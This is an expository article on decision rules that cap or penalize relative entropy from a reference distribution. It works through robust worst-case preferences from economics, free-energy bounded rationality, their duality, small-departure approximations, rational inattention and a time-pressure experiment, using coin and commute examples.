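# Decision rules that limit relative entropy from a reference distribution

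## Background: a reference distribution and departures from it

Some decision rules start from a probability distribution that the decision-maker already has, called the reference distribution, and control how far a second distribution departs from it. They measure the departure by relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and either cap it or penalize it. Economists use such rules to model investors and policymakers who doubt their own forecasts. Researchers on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time and computing power, use them to describe choices that stay close to habit.

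The two uses differ in what the distribution describes. In the own-choice reading, it describes the decision-maker's actions. The reference is her default policy, and she departs from it when doing so is worthwhile. In the worst-case reading, it describes the world. The reference is her best model, and an imagined adversary picks the departure that hurts her most. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) point out in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that the equations are the same up to a sign. But the justifications differ, and a good argument for staying near a default policy may give her no reason to fear models near her best one.

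### Expected utility, lotteries and acts

Both readings modify expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker wants it. An option's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of these numbers, and a rational person picks the option with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered, for a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it she gets 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, which averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes the umbrella.

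Theorists describe options as either lotteries or acts. A lottery gives outcomes with stated probabilities, like a bet on a roulette wheel. An act gives an outcome for each state of the world, with no probabilities attached. Leaving the umbrella at home is the act "wet if it rains, dry and unencumbered if it doesn't", and the walker has to supply the probability of rain herself. Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory on acts of this kind. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) instead let an act give a lottery in each state. Hansen and Sargent repeat their illustration in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, where a horse race that people have only opinions about determines the state, and then a roulette wheel with known odds determines the prize. In the own-choice reading, the decision-maker picks a lottery over her own actions. In the worst-case reading, she ranks acts and doubts the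 probabilities of the states.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks them by expected utility, for some utility function. Most of the axioms are fairly tame (she can compare any two lotteries, her preferences don't run in circles, and so on). The one that matters most here is independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, states it for all lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃ and every probability a above 0 and up to 1:

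L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if aL₁ + (1−a)L₃ ≽ aL₂ + (1−a)L₃

Here ≽ means "is at least as good as", and aL₁ + (1−a)L₃ is the lottery that yields L₁ with probability a and L₃ otherwise. Under the axiom, someone who prefers a weekend in Rome to a weekend in Paris must also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying home to a coin toss between Paris and staying home. Expected utility satisfies the axiom because it is linear in the probabilities, so the same term, (1−a) times the expected utility of L₃, appears on both sides and cancels. Relative entropy is nonlinear in the probabilities, so this cancellation is not guaranteed, and one has to check independence for each decision rule.

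### Relative entropy

For two distributions q and p over the same finite set of outcomes, the relative entropy of q from p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In what follows p is always the reference and q the departure. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The result is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise.

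Take a fair coin as the reference and, as the departure, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.28. Then

KL(q‖p) = 0.28 log(0.28/0.5) + 0.72 log(0.72/0.5) ≈ −0.162 + 0.263 ≈ 0.1 nats.

The 0.1 is the average evidence, in nats, that each toss of the biased coin gives in favour of that coin over the fair one. The evidence from a toss is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), which compares the probabilities of the outcome under the two distributions. Each head counts 0.58 nats against the biased coin, since heads are likelier with a fair one, and each tail counts 0.36 nats in its favour. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* defines relative entropy as the expected logarithm of this ratio under q. At 0.1 nats per toss, the evidence builds slowly. Ten tosses yield one nat on average, or odds of less than 3 to 1 in favour of the biased coin, while a hundred tosses yield ten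 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

The same number determines how quickly the opposite mistake becomes unlikely as the tosses accumulate. By Sanov's theorem, which *Information Theory and Large Deviations in the Foundations of Statistics* sketches, the probability that n tosses of a fair coin look like tosses of the 0.28 coin shrinks roughly as exp(−0.1n). Distributions at a small relative entropy are therefore hard to tell apart without a lot of data. This is a large part of why relative entropy appeals to people who worry that their models are wrong. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) consider a set of models that a decision-maker could not easily distinguish from her own with finite data, and they use relative entropy to bound the set.

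Relative entropy is not a true distance, because it is not symmetric. Swapping the roles of the two coins changes it only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. The difference grows when an outcome is rare under one distribution but not the other. In a QuantEcon example, the reference gives a state probability 0.01 and the departure gives it 0.9. The relative entropy is 3.82 nats, but it falls to 2.22 when the roles are reversed. The average is taken over q, so outcomes that are common under q and rare under p dominate the sum.

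The sum is infinite if q gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under p, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) then has a zero in the denominator. Moving from a fair coin to a two-headed one gives a relative entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats, but moving from a two-headed coin to a fair one gives an infinite relative entropy, because a single tail would refute the reference. Relative entropy can therefore be finite only if q is absolutely continuous with respect to p, and *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) includes the infinite penalty in its definition of a divergence. As a result, no finite limit on relative entropy, and no finite penalty per unit of it, can bring in an outcome that the reference excludes. If a forecast gives a crash probability zero, the investor has no protection against crashes, however little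 she trusts the forecast otherwise.

### Four rules

Combining the two readings with the two forms gives four rules. In the table, E_q is the average under q, U is the utility of the decision-maker's actions, and u(f) is the utility that act f yields in each state. ε is the limit on relative entropy, and λ and θ are penalty rates on it, in utility per nat.

| | Limit form | Penalty form |
|---|---|---|
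| **Own choice** (she picks q, over her actions) | maximise E_q[U] over all q with KL(q‖p) ≤ ε | maximise E_q[U] − λ KL(q‖p) over all q |
| **Worst case** (an adversary picks q, over states) | value f at the minimum of E_q[u(f)] over all q with KL(q‖p) ≤ ε | value f at the minimum of E_q[u(f)] + θ KL(q‖p) over all q |

In the bottom row the decision-maker still has to act: she picks the f with the highest value, so the whole problem is a maximum over a minimum. Economists call the bottom-left rule constraint preferences and the bottom-right rule multiplier preferences. The plus sign in front of θ looks odd until one remembers that the adversary is minimising, so that a charge added to the total discourages him. A high price favours the reference in both rows. With a very large λ the decision-maker simply follows her default, and with a very large θ she trusts her model and maximises expected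 utility. (Many papers on the own-choice reading write the price as a reciprocal, such as 1/β, which reverses the direction.)

A driver takes the main road to work on 90 percent of mornings and a back road on the other 10 percent. Roadworks start on the main road. If she may depart from her habit by a relative entropy of at most 0.1 nats, she can raise the back road to at most about 26 percent of mornings, however long the queue. If she instead incurs a penalty for each nat, there is no such ceiling. Switching completely would be a departure of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, and a bad enough queue will bring her very close to switching completely. In both cases, she cannot take a third road to which her habit gives probability zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues interpret the penalty as the effort of deliberation, where the decision-maker begins with a prior strategy and can revise it only so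 far by thinking. When she cannot revise it at all, she acts from what Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, calls "pure habit".

In the worst-case reading, suppose an investor only partly trusts her forecast, which gives the market an even chance of rising. An asset will bring her a utility of 1 if the market rises and 0 if it falls, so it is worth 0.5 under the forecast. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the adversary can lower the probability of a rise to about 0.28, as the coin calculation showed. The asset is then worth 0.28 to her, and she would prefer a sure 0.4. She also values the opposite bet, which pays when the market falls, at 0.28, because the adversary now raises the probability of a rise. No single probability could make both bets worth so little. The worst-case probability depends on what she holds, which is why QuantEcon describes worst-case probabilities as context specific.

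When the decision-maker chooses the departure from the reference distribution herself, she can use the same 0.1 nats to her advantage. If her default is to toss a fair coin between a good option and a bad one, she can raise the probability of the good one to 0.72.

Hansen and Sargent use the term misspecification for the investor's worry that her model may give flawed probabilities in ways she cannot spell out. They separate it from risk, where she knows the probabilities, and from ambiguity, where she has several models and does not know how to weight them. The difference can be hard to see from her choices alone. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) proves that an investor with logarithmic utility who applies the penalty form values every portfolio exactly as a more risk-averse investor who trusts the model completely would.

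### Where the rules came from

The worst-case reading grew out of control engineering. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied linear systems under random noise and replaced the usual quadratic criterion with the exponential of a quadratic, which makes large errors count for much more (or, with the opposite sign, for less). The best controller was still linear but, unlike the ordinary one, depended on the amount of noise. Jacobson also showed that the same controllers solve two games without randomness, one cooperative and one noncooperative, in which a second player replaces the noise. Peter Whittle developed the exponential criterion further from 1981 under the name risk-sensitive control. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues trace the economic work back to this research through a stochastic version of the robust problem that Petersen,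 James and Dupuis published in 2000.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into economics with *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), published in the *American Economic Review*. Economists already had a theory of worst-case choice, max-min expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had axiomatised in 1989. In that theory, a person holds a set of probability distributions and judges each act by its expected utility under the least favourable one. Their axioms don't specify which distributions belong in the set. Hansen and Sargent included every distribution within a given relative entropy of a single model, so the set can be specified with only that model and one number.

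The own-choice reading comes instead from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, object that expected utility theory ignores the effort of finding the best action, which they treat as physical work. Any decision-maker is a physical system, so changing its probabilities means changing its physical state, and that takes work. In their example, a gas particle in a box stores the information, and compressing the box to a fraction r of its volume requires work proportional to −log r. They derive the top-right rule in the table from this physical account and a few axioms that relate utility to probability. Emanuel Todorov had already used relative entropy as a control cost, and *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) mentions researchers in robot learning who used it to control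 how much information a policy update loses.

Later work has connected the two lines of research. Ortega and Braun recovered risk-sensitive and minimax control by treating the environment as an opponent, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) lists multiplier preferences as a related approach. Hashidate (2026) develops the theory further in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, which considers someone who distrusts each of several models and also the weights she puts on them. Hashidate proves that the penalties for these two doubts combine into one exactly when she applies both at the same rate.

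The common mathematics leaves several questions open. What does the best or worst departure look like, and how much is it worth? Does a person who follows one of these rules choose consistently, and will she still want to carry out today's plan tomorrow? Where do the reference and the size of the limit come from, and why measure departures by relative entropy? And how much can still go wrong when the limit is small, say 0.1 nats from a distribution that looks safe?

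## The optimal departure and its value

The penalty form has an exact solution that can be proved in a few lines of algebra, and the limit form can be reduced to the penalty form. The example throughout is a fair coin with utility 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

### The variational formula

Suppose first that the decision-maker picks q herself and incurs a charge of λ for each nat of departure from p. Consider the distribution

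q*(x) = p(x) exp(U(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(U/λ)].

Each outcome keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one again. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt of p. To see that it is optimal, take logarithms and rearrange:

U(x) = λ log Z + λ log [q*(x)/p(x)].

Now average both sides under any candidate q that she might pick instead, and subtract the charge λ KL(q‖p), which is λ times the average of log [q(x)/p(x)]. The reference p cancels, which leaves

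E_q[U] − λ KL(q‖p) = λ log Z − λ KL(q‖q*).

On the right, only the last term depends on q. Since KL(q‖q*) is positive unless q = q*, the left side can't exceed λ log Z and reaches it only there. Therefore

max over q of {E_q[U] − λ KL(q‖p)} = λ log E_p[exp(U/λ)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, also known as the Gibbs variational formula. The proof needs no calculus, and it also shows that choosing any other q falls short of the best value by exactly λ KL(q‖q*).

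The worst-case version follows by putting −u in place of U and changing the sign of the whole expression:

min over q of {E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p)} = −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)].

The adversary's optimal distribution q* is p(x) exp(−u(x)/θ), again rescaled to sum to one, so bad outcomes gain probability. Hashidate proves this version with the same identity, which shows that the total for any other q exceeds the minimum by θ KL(q‖q*).

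For the coin with θ = 1.06, the tilt multiplies the weight on heads by exp(−1/1.06), about 0.39, and leaves the weight on tails unchanged. The odds of heads are then 0.39 to 1, so the probability of heads is 0.28. The formula gives a value of −1.06 × log(1.39/2), or about 0.386, which is the sum of an expected payoff of 0.280 and a penalty of 0.106 for a departure of 0.1 nats.

The adversary has no better choice. If he leaves the coin fair, the total is 0.5, which is 0.114 above the minimum. This gap is 1.06 times the relative entropy of the fair coin from the 0.28 coin, about 0.107 nats, as the identity implies. If he makes tails certain, the expected payoff drops to zero, but the penalty rises to 1.06 × log 2, so the total is about 0.735.

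A decision-maker who tilts the same coin in her own favour, at the same rate, raises heads to 0.72. Her free energy is 0.720 − 0.106 = 0.614. Grau-Moya and colleagues cover both signs with one expression,

(1/β) log E_p[exp(βU)],

where a positive β is 1/λ and a negative β is −1/θ. As β goes to zero the expression approaches the plain average under p. It approaches the best possible outcome as β goes to plus infinity and the worst as β goes to minus infinity. They also allow a positive β for beliefs about the world, which describes an optimist who leans towards the models that suit her.

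The formula can also be turned around to describe relative entropy itself. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) expresses relative entropy as the largest value of E_q[f] − log E_p[exp(f)] over all bounded functions f. Every f therefore gives an inequality relating an average under q, an exponential average under p, and the relative entropy between the two. The survey uses a different proof, which starts from a dual formula that holds for a whole family of divergences. Adding a constant to f changes nothing essential, so one can choose the best constant, and this choice produces the logarithm.

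### Solving the limit form

Under a limit there is no charge, but one can introduce a fictitious one. Let θ be any positive number and q any distribution within the limit. Then KL(q‖p) − ε is zero or negative, so adding θ times it can't raise the total:

E_q[u] ≥ E_q[u] + θ [KL(q‖p) − ε] ≥ −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)] − θε.

The second inequality is the variational formula. The right-hand side no longer contains q, so it is a floor under the adversary's best result, and there is one such floor for each θ. Here θ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on the constraint. If the tilt at rate θ has a relative entropy of exactly ε, both inequalities become equalities at that tilt, and the floor is exact. The worst case is therefore the highest floor:

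min over KL(q‖p) ≤ ε of E_q[u] = max over θ > 0 of {−θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)] − θε}.

The right-hand side is called the dual problem. It requires a search over one number, θ, rather than every distribution near p, and even a poor guess at θ gives a valid lower bound. With ε = 0.1, the coin's lower bound is 0.233 at θ = 0.5 and 0.238 at θ = 2, and it peaks at 0.280 when θ is about 1.06. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) uses the corresponding form for costs, where the worst case is a maximum and the dual is a minimum. The same form gives the best result the decision-maker can achieve under a limit, which is the smallest value of λ log E_p[exp(U/λ)] + λε over positive λ. For the coin, this is 0.720.

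It remains to find the tilt that uses up the limit. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, works with the function ψ(β) = log E_p[exp(βU)]. Its slope ψ′(β) is the expected utility under the tilt with exponent β, and the tilt's relative entropy is βψ′(β) − ψ(β). So one solves

βψ′(β) − ψ(β) = ε,

taking the positive root for the best case and the negative root for the worst. There is at most one root on each side. As β grows, the expected utility under the tilt rises at a rate equal to the variance of utility under that same tilt, as *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) also shows for expected losses. Unless the utility is constant, this variance is positive, so the relative entropy keeps increasing as β moves away from zero in either direction. For the coin the roots are ±0.943, or ±1/1.06.

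*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) illustrates the solution with two tangents to the graph of ψ against β, both drawn from the point at height −ε on the vertical axis. The slope of the left tangent is the worst expected utility, and the slope of the right tangent is usually the best. For the coin, the slopes are 0.28 and 0.72.

They also relate the worst case to a reverse problem in statistics. Suppose someone learns only that the coin's average payoff is 0.28, and wants the distribution with that average that is closest to a fair coin in relative entropy. With more than two outcomes, many distributions can share an average, and the closest is again the exponential tilt. This follows from the identity above, because among distributions with the same expected utility only the term KL(q‖q*) varies, and it is smallest at q*.

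This pattern fails when the limit ε is large enough. If the worst outcome has reference probability b, the adversary can make it certain at a relative entropy of log(1/b). Once ε reaches that level he does so, and raising ε further doesn't help him. For the coin, the threshold is log 2. Beyond it, no positive θ matches the limit, because a finite tilt always leaves some chance of heads. Breuer and Csiszár mention portfolios of long bonds, whose losses are bounded, as a practical example.

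### Why the limit and the penalty can rank options differently

For a given option, each limit below the threshold has a matching penalty rate that leads to the same worst-case distribution. The matching rate depends on the option, so the choice between the limit and the penalty is more than a matter of convenience. The tilt depends only on the ratio u/θ, so if the prize is ten times larger, θ must also be ten times larger to keep the tilt the same.

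| Prize on heads | Average under a fair coin | Limit form, ε = 0.1 | Rate matching that limit | Penalty form, θ = 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.80 | 10.6 | 0.735 |

Under the limit, the adversary moves the probability of heads to 0.28 whatever the prize, so the coin's value is proportional to the prize. Under the penalty, he weighs the penalty against the prize. He barely changes the probability when the prize is 0.1, but makes tails almost certain when it is 10. The penalty for making tails certain is 0.735, so the coin's value cannot exceed 0.735, however large the prize.

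The limit and the penalty therefore lead to different decisions in some simple choices. Offered a sure utility of 1 or the coin with a prize of 10, a decision-maker with the limit takes the coin and one with the penalty takes the sure thing. Offered a sure 0.04 or the coin with a prize of 0.1, the decision-maker with the limit takes the sure thing and the one with the penalty takes the coin. No single θ reproduces the limit's ranking of all these options.

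Even where the rates match, the values differ, because the penalty form adds the penalty term to the worst-case expectation. QuantEcon gives an example with two equally likely states, logarithmic utility, and consumption of 3 in one state and 1 in the other. It sets θ = 2 and ε = 0.036 so that both forms have the same worst-case probabilities at that plan. The decision-maker would then make the same small trades between the two states under either form, and asset prices would be the same. But she would accept certain consumption of about 1.61 in place of the plan under the penalty and 1.50 under the limit, compared with 1.73 if she trusted the model. Someone who infers her doubts from asset prices alone can't tell whether 1.61 or 1.50 is the right value.

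The limit and penalty forms also differ near certainty. In QuantEcon's plots, the limit form's indifference curves have a kink where consumption is equal in both states, while the penalty form's are smooth. The worst-case probability jumps at the kink. As a result, someone with a limit of 0.1 nats and nothing yet at stake will pay at most 0.28 per unit of prize for a bet on heads but wants at least 0.72 to sell one. Under the penalty form, she would buy at any price below 0.5 if the stake were small enough.

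The two forms still agree in one direction. If an option is best on some menu under the limit, and θ* is its matching rate, then it is also best on that menu under a penalty at θ*. No other option can have a higher floor at θ*, because a floor never exceeds an option's value under the limit. Each floor is the option's penalty value minus θ*ε, and θ*ε is the same for every option, so the option with the highest floor also has the highest penalty value. The reverse can fail. If the choice is between the coin with a prize of 1 and a sure 0.33, the coin is better under the penalty at 1.06, where it is worth 0.386, but the sure thing is better under the matching limit, where the coin is worth only 0.280. This kind of mismatch disappears if she can also choose any blend of the options, with a weighted average of their utilities in every state, as an investor roughly can by dividing her money between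 assets.

In the own-choice reading, the same issue concerns how far she moves from her default. Grau-Moya and colleagues begin with an upper limit on relative entropy, then replace it with a penalty at rate 1/α. For a single decision, this gives the same choice if α is chosen to suit that decision. But they keep α fixed across all the situations an agent meets, so the agent no longer has a fixed limit. Suppose a person starts with even odds between two options. With a limit of 0.1 nats, she picks the better one 72 percent of the time, whether it is better by 1 or by 10. With a penalty of 1.06 per nat, she picks it 72 percent of the time when it is better by 1 but more than 99.9 percent of the time when it is better by 10. As a description of effort, the penalty suits someone who can decide how long to think, while the limit suits someone whose time is fixed.

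### Small departures

When the departure is small, both forms reduce to familiar statistics. Write μ for the mean of utility under the reference and σ for its standard deviation. QuantEcon expands the logarithm in the penalty formula as a series, which gives

−θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)] ≈ μ − σ²/(2θ).

The next term is κ₃/(6θ²), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of utility from its mean and measures how lopsided the distribution is. If utility has a normal distribution, this term and all later ones are zero, so the approximation is exact. For the coin at θ = 1.06, the approximation gives 0.382, and the true value is 0.386.

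The limit form follows from its dual. Put the approximation in place of the exact penalty value, and the problem is to maximise μ − σ²/(2θ) − θε over θ. The best θ is σ/√(2ε), and substituting it gives

min over KL(q‖p) ≤ ε of E_q[u] ≈ μ − σ√(2ε).

For the coin, the approximation gives 0.276, and the true value is 0.280. The best case uses a plus sign instead of a minus and gives 0.724, compared with a true value of 0.720. The intermediate result θ ≈ σ/√(2ε) also explains the disagreements in the table, because it makes the matching penalty rate proportional to the option's standard deviation. A limit lowers an option's value in proportion to its standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the stake, whereas a penalty lowers it in proportion to the variance, which shrinks with the square of the stake and so becomes negligible for small bets.

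Because of the square root, reducing ε a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, reduces the loss in expected utility only by a factor of about ten. At ε = 0.001, the coin's worst case is still about 0.478.

Lam derives the next term for the limit form, which is εκ₃/(3σ²) and has the same sign in the best and worst cases. For a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 nats, the standard deviation term alone gives worst and best cases of 0.058 and 0.142. The correction raises them to 0.060 and 0.145, which match the exact values to three decimal places. Because the gain is rare, the best case is farther from the mean than the worst case is.

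Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the leading term to measure how fragile a decision is. They call it worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the set of models begins to grow. For relative entropy, it is √2 times the standard deviation of the cost, with √ε as the measure of the set's size. They obtain the same result, up to a constant factor, for every smooth divergence of the same general type. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) likewise finds that robust optimisation with a smooth divergence is almost the same as trading off the mean against the variance.

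The approximations fail badly when the departure is large. At ε = log 2, the standard-deviation formula values the coin at −0.09, although the coin can't pay less than zero. For the prize of 10 at θ = 1.06, the variance formula gives −6.8, but the true value is 0.735. The variance formula is accurate only when the spread of utilities is small compared with θ, and the standard-deviation formula only when ε is small.

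### When the exponential average is infinite

E_p[exp(−u/θ)] is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes, but it can be infinite when losses are unbounded. Suppose the loss x has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its density is exp(−x), and utility is −x. The penalty formula then averages exp(x/θ) over this distribution, and the average is finite only if θ is greater than 1. The value is −1.39 at θ = 2 and −2.64 at θ = 1.1, and it falls without bound as θ approaches 1. When θ is 1 or less, the tilt does not exist because its weights would add up to infinity, and the adversary can push the total as low as he likes. This is why QuantEcon allows only values of θ above some lower bound.

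In this example, the limit form gives a finite answer for every finite limit. A limit of 0.1 nats raises the expected loss from 1 to about 1.52, with a matching θ of 2.94. Breuer and Csiszár also find intermediate cases, where the exponential average and its slope are still finite at the last admissible rate. In these cases, once the limit exceeds a certain size, the worst case is finite but no distribution attains it, so the adversary can only approach it. They prove that the worst-case expected utility is minus infinity for every positive limit if the exponential average is infinite at every θ, as it is for losses with heavier tails.

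## Choosing actions near a default: the free-energy rule

Suppose someone has to pick the longest straw from a heap. She can measure them all if there are only five, but if there are a hundred thousand in no particular order, she does better to pull out straws at random until one seems long enough. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* uses this example to show when expected utility theory becomes impractical. Under the theory, she should take the longest straw, but the theory gives no way to decide how much measuring is worth doing to find it.

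If a decision-maker tries to maximise utility minus the effort of measuring it, she faces an infinite regress. The new problem is usually harder than the first, and solving it takes effort that she ought to subtract too. Ortega and his co-authors avoid the regress by assuming that she doesn't reason about her own effort. She tries to maximise utility, runs out of time at a moment she can't foresee, and acts on whatever she has reached. To an observer, her choices look as if she were maximising the free energy E_q[U] − λ KL(q‖p), where p describes the habits she started with.

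Interruption alone doesn't guarantee this formula. If a decision-maker's default is a fair coin toss between a good option and a bad one, and she has time for exactly two tosses before keeping the better result, she gets the good option 75 percent of the time, however much is at stake. Under the penalty form with a fixed λ, that percentage would depend on the stake.

### An exchange rate between utility and probability

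Ortega and Braun start from the probabilities with which someone chooses. They take an event B, such as "she drives to work", and a narrower event A, such as "she drives by the back road", and define the utility gain from narrowing B to A as U(A) − U(B). They then assume that

1. the gain depends only on the conditional probability P(A|B), through some function f;
2. gains add up when she narrows her choice in stages;
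3. a higher conditional probability means a higher gain.

If she narrows her choice in two stages, with probabilities r and s, the assumptions require

f(rs) = f(r) + f(s).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are f(r) = λ log r, for some positive λ. Halving a probability therefore always corresponds to the same difference in utility, λ log 2, or about 0.69λ.

The rule treats an agent's habits p(x) as existing utilities λ log p(x), up to a constant. A new situation adds U(x), and converting the total back into probabilities gives p(x) exp(U(x)/λ), rescaled to sum to one, which is the exponential tilt. If a driver takes the main road nine times out of ten and the back road otherwise, her habit gives the main road a utility advantage of λ log 9, or about 2.2λ. Roadworks have to lower the main road's utility by that much before she takes the back road half the time.

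The first assumption is a strong claim about behaviour, and the other two add little to it. Under the first, odds of three to one always correspond to the same difference in utility, whether she is choosing a biscuit or a house. Someone who maximises expected utility violates it, since she picks the best option every time, however small its advantage. Anyone who accepts the assumption therefore also accepts that choice is random and that its randomness has a fixed scale. The second assumption holds automatically, because a gain is a difference between two values of U and the intermediate value cancels when she adds two stages. The third only fixes the sign of λ and excludes some badly behaved functions.

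The 2015 paper derives the same logarithm from the cost of searching. A person draws options at random from a set B until she hits a target set A, which takes 1/P(A|B) draws on average. If the cost depends only on P(A|B), adds up over stages and is lower for easier targets, it must be proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Here additivity is a substantive assumption, and a doubtful one. Suppose that one option in ten meets a first requirement, and one in ten of those meets a second. Finding an option that meets both takes 100 draws on average. If she can first find an option that meets the first requirement and then draw only from options that meet it, the search takes 10 + 10 = 20 draws. The logarithmic cost is the same for both searches, because log 100 = log 10 + log 10.

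### Choosing without examining every option

As λ approaches zero she almost always picks the best option, but how small λ has to be depends on the default. An option with a default probability of one in a thousand must beat all the others by 6.9λ before she picks it even half the time. If several options tie for best, she divides her choices among them in proportion to their default probabilities, because the tilt multiplies each by the same factor. (*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes an even split in this limit, which is right only if the default treats the tied options equally.)

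Working out the tilt from its formula would require the utility of every option, which is just what she can't afford. But she only needs one draw from the tilted distribution, and she can get it by rejection sampling:

1. Draw an option x from the default.
2. Accept it with probability exp((U(x) − U_max)/λ), where U_max is the highest utility available.
3. If she rejects it, draw again.

On any given draw, the probability that she draws x and accepts it is p(x) exp((U(x) − U_max)/λ). This is proportional to the tilt, so the option she finally accepts has exactly that distribution. In the coin example with λ = 1.06, she always accepts heads and accepts tails with probability 0.39, so she needs 1.44 tosses on average and ends with heads 72 percent of the time.

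The procedure saves more work when there are many options. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* simulates a million options whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, with a uniform default. At λ = 0.1, the procedure takes about 19 draws on average and yields an average utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a single random draw. Ten million similarly spread options would also take about 19 draws, and a decision-maker could examine many of the draws in parallel. The savings disappear as λ approaches zero, because the expected number of draws for the original million options climbs towards a million.

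But she has to know U_max. If she sets it at 1 when the best option is worth only 0.5, then at λ = 0.1 she needs about 150 times as many draws. If she sets it too low, she always accepts any option above that value, so she no longer favours the best of them.

### When the default is itself optimal: rational inattention

So far the default has been given. In a version that follows from Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, the decision-maker also chooses the default. Sims introduced the theory to economics in 2003, treating attention as a limited capacity to take in information about the state of the world. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what this implies for choices among a few options, and Melo (2026) restates their model in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*.

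Let μ(s) be the probability of state s, and let q(a|s) be the probability that she takes action a in that state. Write q̄(a) for how often she takes action a overall, averaged over states. If she is charged for departing from a default p in every state, her average departure splits into two parts:

Σ μ(s) KL(q(·|s)‖p) = Σ μ(s) KL(q(·|s)‖q̄) + KL(q̄‖p).

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q̄. The cheapest default is therefore her own average behaviour. What remains is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much her action reveals about the state. If she ignores the state, it is zero. The best policy is still an exponential tilt, now of q̄:

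q(a|s) = q̄(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ_b q̄(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ).

Suppose the main road is faster on 80 percent of mornings and the back road on the other 20 percent, and that being on the faster road is worth 1. With λ = 0.5, the driver takes the main road 89 percent of the time overall. She picks the faster road on 98 percent of the mornings when the main road is faster, but on only 47 percent of the others. If λ rises above about 0.72, checking the traffic isn't worth the effort, and she always takes the main road. This can happen because the optimal default can give the back road zero probability, whereas under a fixed default that gave it any positive probability, she would still sometimes take it.

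Melo combines this theory with the worst-case reading by letting an adversary choose the probabilities of the states from a set around the decision maker's best estimate. The formula for her choices stays the same, except that the worst-case probabilities replace her own.

Free energy has a different meaning in active inference, Karl Friston's neuroscience theory, in which an organism minimises a quantity that depends on its beliefs about the hidden causes of what it senses. The algebra is closely related. If the reference is the organism's prior belief, utility is the log-likelihood of its observations and λ = 1, then the exponential tilt is Bayes' rule, and Friston's free energy is the quantity in this report's formula with the sign reversed. But the distribution in active inference describes beliefs about the world, not actions as in the own-choice reading. Active inference also represents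 preferences as probabilities of observations instead of using a separate utility function, so an organism acts to bring about what it expects to observe.

### Do people fall back on a default?

If thinking time sets the penalty rate, people in a hurry should move towards their habits rather than towards random choice. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested this by giving puzzles to 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle was a logical formula shown as a ring of six patterns, and participants had to set three colours so that every pattern matched at least one of them. Only one of the eight possible settings worked. After 90 practice trials of 10 seconds each, participants did 285 test trials of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long each would last.

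Ortega and Stocker then fitted the penalty form, with one rate for each duration and a separate set of utilities for each puzzle. The average error was 0.0347 bits, compared with 0.0498 for a version without a default, in which choices become uniformly random as time runs out. The fitted value of 1/λ rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed. Participants' habits were also reasonable, since they favoured the setting that solved the most frequent puzzle, although they also favoured all black or all white, which was less useful.

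The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Ortega and Stocker estimated the default from the same choices they were explaining, which gave the better model more parameters to fit. Every puzzle had one right answer, yet the fitted utilities were fairly flat for a puzzle that participants had not practised, so the utilities reflect how well people knew the answer as much as how much they wanted it. The experiment does support the claim that a single number can describe most of the effect of time.

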